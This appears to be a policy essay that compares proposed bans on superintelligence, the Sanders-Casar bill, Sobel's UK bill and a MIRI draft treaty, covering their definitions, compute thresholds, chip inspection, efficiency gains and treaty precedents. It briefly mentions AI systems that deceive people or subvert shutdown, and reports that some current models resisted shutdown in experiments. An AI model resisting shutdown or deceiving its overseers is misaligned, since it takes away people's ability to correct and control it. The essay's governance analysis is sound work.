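The definition of superintelligence changed in the three weeks between the bill's announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar in early September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Suppose a regulator tests a model on 100 kinds of intellectual work, and it beats people at 40, equals them at 30 and does worse at 30. The model is probably a superintelligence under the summary, because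 it matches or exceeds people at 70 tasks, but not under the bill, which counts only the 40 at which it beats them.

The result also depends on whether "people" means ordinary adults or specialists, and on who writes the list. If the model is good at mathematics, a regulator who splits mathematics into 21 subjects gives it 20 more wins. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises the similar problem that regulators would have to decide how broad a range of improvements is unacceptable.

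This vagueness matters more in a criminal law than in a safety guideline. American courts can strike down a criminal law if it doesn't tell ordinary people what it forbids, and engineers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. The 10²⁵ threshold is much clearer. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every word fragment in the data, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments needs

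6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

An engineer can do this calculation in advance and see that the model falls below the threshold, so the temporary pause is easier to enforce than the permanent ban.

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which would be far milder than a ban. An earlier announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also included systems that can subvert shutdown commands. Some models already on sale have resisted shutdown in extreme experiments, so such wording could cover existing products.

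### Sobel's bill

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. ControlAI, Miotti's group, drafted it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities".

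The definition doesn't mention intelligence, so nobody has to count tasks or choose which humans to compare the system with. It comes closer than the American definition to what Miotti fears, a system that governments can't control. But it could cover systems that few people would call superintelligent. An agent that could shut down every police control room in the country might qualify even if it could do nothing else well.

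Whether a system qualifies would also depend on Britain's defences. If the police fixed the security hole the agent relied on, the same agent might become legal. A regulator would therefore have to test the state's weaknesses as well as the system, and could not safely publish the results. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the inputs that could contribute to building superintelligence.

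### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as any AI with "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so their draft also treats unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

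Those limits are on the amount of computation used in training. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what trained systems can do, but they say no one can confidently predict this before training, so they use computation as a stand-in.

### Three systems under three definitions

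These proposals differ considerably when applied to particular systems. The table uses two neural networks as examples: GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The non-neural example is Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University that beat four leading professionals in 2017.

| Rule | GPT-6 Astra | AlphaFold | Libratus |
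|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar ban | Arguable | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Stays on sale, but no retraining | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sobel ban | Depends on what it could do to British authorities | Allowed | Allowed |
| MIRI draft | Stays in use, but no large-scale retraining | Allowed | Allowed |

(OpenAI hasn't published how much computation Astra took, but it was almost certainly above both thresholds.)

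All three proposals would leave AlphaFold alone, as their supporters promise. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training the 2020 version took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, which is below even MIRI's threshold for monitoring. But ESM3, a 2024 network that generates and predicts proteins, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to its developers. That is slightly more than MIRI's draft permits. The draft allows exemptions for safe uses such as medical technology, but without one, a laboratory training a successor to ESM3 would be legally presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

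The Sanders-Casar precursor clause could also cover narrow systems. A protein model might help somebody design a toxin, and Libratus won at poker by bluffing, so a literal reader could say that both have precursor characteristics. A sensible department would exempt them, but the exemption would depend on the department's judgement rather than the definition.

A superintelligence built entirely from hand-written rules would fall under the capability definitions but not the compute thresholds, because it would have no training run. Lawmakers can forbid a capability in general terms, but they can check in advance only for large-scale training, which at present means training large neural networks. In practice, a ban by capability therefore becomes a ban on neural networks above a certain size. MIRI's draft goes further by allowing only techniques on an approved list for training between its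 two thresholds.

### Permanent and unilateral

In September, Gary Marcus objected to a permanent, unilateral ban, although he wants companies to recall their agents and the US to make a deal with China. His objections to the ban being permanent and to it being unilateral are not equally strong.

A permanent ban includes no plan for what should happen if researchers learn to build superintelligence safely. But Congress can repeal any law, so in practice a permanent ban means that people who want to build superintelligence would have to win a vote to repeal it. Anyone who thinks the burden of proof belongs on developers may see this as an advantage.

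The objection that a ban in one country wouldn't stop development elsewhere is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues, who want a much stricter regime than Marcus does, estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, Miotti likewise says that a national law doesn't solve the problem of superintelligence developed elsewhere. Both bills therefore direct their governments to seek an international ban. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people oppose a compulsory American pause before such an agreement exists, but he doesn't want to wait for one. A country that has already stopped might be more persuasive in negotiations, though it would have less to offer in exchange.

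Neither bill is close to becoming law. In December the American bill was still in committee in both houses, and it will expire when a new Congress meets in January unless it passes first. Sanders says he will reintroduce it then. Democrats will control both houses, but Trump would probably veto the bill, since he calls AI a race and rejects what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" it. A ban has some support on the right. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon already campaign against data centres, and Bannon signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

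More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government said it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that bills from individual members rarely become law and that this one was unlikely to get much further without government support.

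### Chips and researchers under inspection

MIRI's draft is the most detailed plan for enforcing a ban. The US and China would lead a coalition, and each would hold a veto on its executive council. Within 120 days, every member would have to move any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

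A laboratory that wanted to train a model using more than 10²² operations would first hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and could later ask for copies of the partly trained model. Anyone could train smaller models freely.

The draft's limits on chips and training fit together fairly well. Sixteen H100s, which one person could legally own as a group, do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. They could pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but would take about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴. Someone with 100 such groups, worth about $50 million, could in theory reach 10²⁴ in a week by linking them. The draft forbids this, and ordinary internet connections would make it slower, but inspectors would have to notice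 it happening.

Limiting chips isn't enough, because better algorithms also improve AI. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general models more capable or help people evade inspection. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

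This estimate may already be out of date. AI agents now do some of the research at frontier companies, and inspectors can't interview an agent's colleagues or expect it to blow the whistle. A government that wanted to cheat could give a few trusted scientists a large number of agents. The agents would still need chips to run on, so inspecting how people use existing models would be as important as inspecting how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues concede that controls on use would be more invasive than controls on training.

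### How a threshold wears out

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective each year, because researchers learn to get the same performance from less computation. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times the permitted amount today, and training becomes g times more efficient every year. The model fits under the limit after t years, where

gᵗ = 100, so t = log 100 / log g

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, the threshold would last 4.2 years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would last about 2.6 years. A single breakthrough would also shorten this period. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If a similar invention arrived on the day the threshold took effect, the threshold would last 2.4 years instead of 4.2.

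Regulators could lower the limit to keep pace. The Sanders-Casar bill would have the new department adjust its threshold annually, and the MIRI draft allows emergency changes. But inspectors would also have to watch smaller groups of chips. If the monitoring threshold had to fall by a factor of 3 each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, about 2 after two and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues admit that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous at this rate, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

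MIRI's plan therefore depends heavily on its restrictions on research. If they slowed efficiency gains to a factor of 1.2 a year, the same threshold would last 25 years, but if they failed, the plan would bring only a short pause.

Under a compute limit, efficiency at permitted model sizes might improve more slowly than 3 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that many past improvements, above all the transformer, help large models much more than small ones. But researchers can also improve a model after training, for instance by letting it reason for longer before it answers, and a limit on training would not prevent that. Scher and colleagues call this an early sign that the technical situation could get worse if governments delay.

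### Models already downloaded

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of them were open-weight. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using copies they have already downloaded. Their draft would instead ban retraining such a model with more than 10²³ operations, which would take 16 H100s at least ten weeks. This limit would prevent large improvements, but removing a model's safeguards takes far fewer operations.

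The Sanders-Casar pause is stricter in one respect, because it forbids any fine-tuning of a model above its threshold. A student who spent an afternoon fine-tuning a downloaded model to answer questions about medieval Latin could be breaking the law, and it is hard to see how anyone would find out. But the pause would not cover two open-weight models, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, because training them took only roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

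A ban works much better before anyone releases a dangerous open-weight model than afterwards. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That could work for a model on one company's servers, but the department couldn't destroy weights that 10,000 people have copied. Advocates can fairly reply that this is a reason to act early. Opponents can reply that if today's open-weight models are safe enough to leave in circulation, as the MIRI draft assumes, the case for a strict limit just below their size depends on guesses about later models.

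### American and Chinese incentives

An international ban would need the US and China to give up something each thinks the other wants. Trump told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he is right, each country would do best to persuade the other to stop and then carry on in secret. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, including whoever built it, in which case neither country would gain from building it first.

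A simple calculation shows how much depends on this belief. Suppose a leader values winning the race at 100, losing it at −100, nobody building superintelligence at 0 and the death of everyone at −1,000. These numbers are invented. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, a country that secretly breaks an agreement while the other keeps it can expect

100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

Cheating on a partner who keeps the agreement is better than keeping it, which has a value of 0, only if the risk p is below about 9%. A leader who thinks the risk is 2% will want to cheat whatever the other side does. One who thinks it is 20% won't want to cheat a partner who is keeping the agreement, but would race rather than lose if the partner seemed to be cheating. Inspections could therefore decide what the second leader does, but can't do much to change the first leader's mind. Scher and colleagues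 recognise this, and say that neither government was concerned enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

Scher and colleagues take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as their main model. The treaty has about 190 members, and inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. It shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspections of a technology that also has peaceful uses. But India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without joining, Israel is widely believed to have done the same, and North Korea left and built them too. For nuclear weapons, this is a fairly good record over more than 50 years, but Scher and colleagues say that a ban on superintelligence must avoid even one such failure. Their draft therefore goes further than the NPT and commits members to help stop non-members from building it, or at least not to obstruct those efforts. If sanctions failed, members could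 disrupt a project by other means, which raises the possibility of military conflict over a data centre.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker in other ways. The NPT let five countries keep their weapons, whereas the MIRI draft would have the two leading countries stop first. Uranium enrichment takes specialised plants with few other uses, but companies already own AI chips in enormous numbers and use them for ordinary business. Someone who steals a model's weights can also copy them for almost nothing, which isn't possible with a stolen bomb.

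### How an agreement would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how the agreements in these plans would end, which most drafts treat briefly. He surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that they mostly say how a country can leave, and that none specifies conditions under which the treaty has achieved its purpose and ends.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, so that members would have time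 to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

Automatic expiry gives members an exit they can trust, which may persuade more of them to join. But it favours any country that wants the agreement to end, since that country only has to refuse every proposed condition and extension. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, it would be 243 times higher after five years and almost 2,200 times higher after seven. A developer that stockpiled chips in the meantime could make a very large jump on the day the limit expired. Finke warns that companies confident of expiry would use the time to prepare for it.

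The limits in MIRI's draft instead last until the danger has passed, which could take decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence. These conditions concern the risk itself, but members would argue about whether researchers had met them. Finke finds that conditions that are easier to check are usually weaker evidence of safety. A fixed date is perfectly clear but provides almost no evidence of safety. A rule that limits relax after a year without AI incidents is nearly as clear, but a country that wanted to keep the ban could stage an incident.

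The Sanders-Casar pause ends when a government department is fully staffed and has written its rules. This condition is unusual because it depends on the department's progress rather than on the danger. A president who disliked the rules could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. A president could also end the pause by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules.

Past treaties have often ended when a major power decided to leave. The US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it prevented defences against new threats. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting limits below what countries already had. That treaty did lead countries to scrap warships, but it ended after Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. By then, several members had broken its terms or spirit.

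### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful ban on a useful technology is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals it controls. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam until scientists found they were destroying the ozone layer.

Substitutes explain a good deal of the Montreal Protocol's success, but some became available only after governments signed it. Manufacturers could easily replace CFCs in spray cans with other gases or a simple pump, and the US banned most CFC sprays in 1978. For refrigerators, companies had ideas for replacement coolants but few products to sell when governments signed the protocol, so the original text required only a 50% cut, spread over more than ten years. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them,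 and in 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out. The protocol had created a market for substitutes, which then made stricter limits acceptable. Asthma inhalers kept an exemption for many years because patients had no good alternative.

A ban on all neural networks would fail the test of whether substitutes exist. Banks could often replace neural networks in lending, but nobody has a substitute for general chatbots or for the best image recognition. A ban on superintelligence does better, since existing AI would still be available and could provide some of the same benefits. But existing AI would not provide the military and economic lead that governments hope to get from superintelligence.

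The Montreal Protocol also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside it, gave poorer countries more time to comply and set up a fund to pay their costs. A ban on superintelligence could copy these incentives by offering chips and access to approved AI. Detection would be harder to copy. Around 2013, somebody began producing large amounts of one banned CFC again. Scientists monitoring the gas in the atmosphere noticed and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the findings became public. Training a neural network leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to look for chips and electricity use.

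### Concentrated chip supply

Advocates answer that chips are easier to track than most software. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Whoever controlled a few factories would therefore control nearly the whole supply of new chips. How much this helps depends on the size of the training run. The table shows roughly how many H100s someone would need to finish a run in 90 days, assuming the chips achieve 40% of their top speed and cost the same as in the MIRI draft.

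| Training run | H100s needed | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's ban) | 325 | $10 million |
| 10²⁵ operations (Sanders-Casar pause) | 3,250 | $100 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,500 | $1 billion |

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would be hard to hide because it would need more than 30,000 chips and about as much electricity as a small town. Satellite images, suppliers or power companies could reveal it. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only a few hundred chips and about half a megawatt, and would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

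Smugglers already move far more chips than that. Grunewald and Fist (2025), at the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 despite American export controls. The high end of that range would be enough for many secret runs at MIRI's limit. China is also developing its own chip industry, partly because of those controls, so the supply will probably become less concentrated.

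Scher and colleagues also propose using sales records, electricity use, inspections and informants to find chips that companies already own. With China's cooperation, this search would be much more effective than export controls, which China has every reason to evade. But an incomplete search would miss small groups first, and these groups become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

The advocates' answer is therefore convincing for the largest training runs if the US and China both want the ban to work. A limit at or above 10²⁵ operations could then probably hold for several years. Whether it lasted for decades would depend mostly on the research restrictions, and governments have much less experience of monitoring research than of counting machines.
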